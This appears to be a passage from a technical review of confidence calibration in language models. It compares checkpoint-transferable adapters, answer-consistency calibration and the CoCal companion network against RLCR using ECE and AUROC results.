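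An adapter that performs well on one checkpoint may not work after the model's next update. When Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on two checkpoints but gave it random labels for the second, its performance generally collapsed on the second without getting worse on the first. Many ways of computing confidence work equally well on one version of a model, and ordinary training doesn't favour those that will keep working on later versions. Training on several early checkpoints instead of one helped in some cases. It raised contrast AUROC on later checkpoints from 0.642 to 0.806 for Marin 8B on TriviaQA, but made no difference for Olmo 3 7B.

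The adapters transferred well only when they expressed confidence through each checkpoint's own output layer. In early experiments, a separately trained confidence head did not transfer in the same way. A readout like the one in the accuracy study might therefore be more likely to fail after a model update than confidence the model writes out.

Answer consistency avoids some of these problems because it can be remeasured on the current model without an answer key. Calibrating it still requires graded answers, but these can apparently come from earlier versions of the model. A correction curve fitted to earlier checkpoints reduced the ECE of later checkpoints' consistency to below 0.03 in all six combinations of model and dataset, though it didn't improve AUROC on the contrast sets. However, these checkpoints were successive stages of ordinary pretraining. An old curve might well become invalid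 after reinforcement learning on correctness, which can make answer probabilities much too high.

### Learning confidence while the model learns

Reinforcement learning on correctness produces new answers and grades at every step, so keeping a confidence predictor up to date during training takes little extra computation. RLCR uses these grades to reward the model's own stated confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, instead train a small separate network called a companion. Their method, CoCal, feeds the companion the model's final-layer hidden states for a response and trains it to predict whether the response was correct. The companion has its own weights, so training it cannot make the model's answers worse.

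The researchers save the hidden states and grades as the model improves, then train the companion on them in chronological order. Each grade stays paired with its original hidden state, and the training data includes states from both weak and strong versions of the model. Early mistakes are particularly useful because they become rare as the model improves.

One version of CoCal labels each response as right or wrong. Another labels a correct response with the share of correct answers in its group, and a wrong response with 0. The second label depends on how reliably the model solved the question at that point in training, so early labels can understate the model's later ability.

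On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B with CoCal had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.105 and 0.857 for RLCR. RLCR's answers were also 9.9 percentage points less accurate on average. Since the two models gave different answers, part of the difference in AUROC could come from the answers rather than the confidence.

A comparison with a predictor trained only after the model had finished learning is fairer, because it used the same finished model, the same kind of network, and the same number of responses per question. Ni and colleagues report that CoCal estimated confidence better than this predictor, with a larger advantage when they moved from mathematics to factual questions. This result is compatible with the benefit of fresh labels in the checkpoint study, because CoCal uses the latest labels as well as the earlier ones. In both studies, training on several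 versions of a model helped.

Like other correctness probes, the companion needs access to hidden states and leaves the model's stated confidence unchanged. The companion could supply current labels for training that stated confidence, but Ni and colleagues did not try this.
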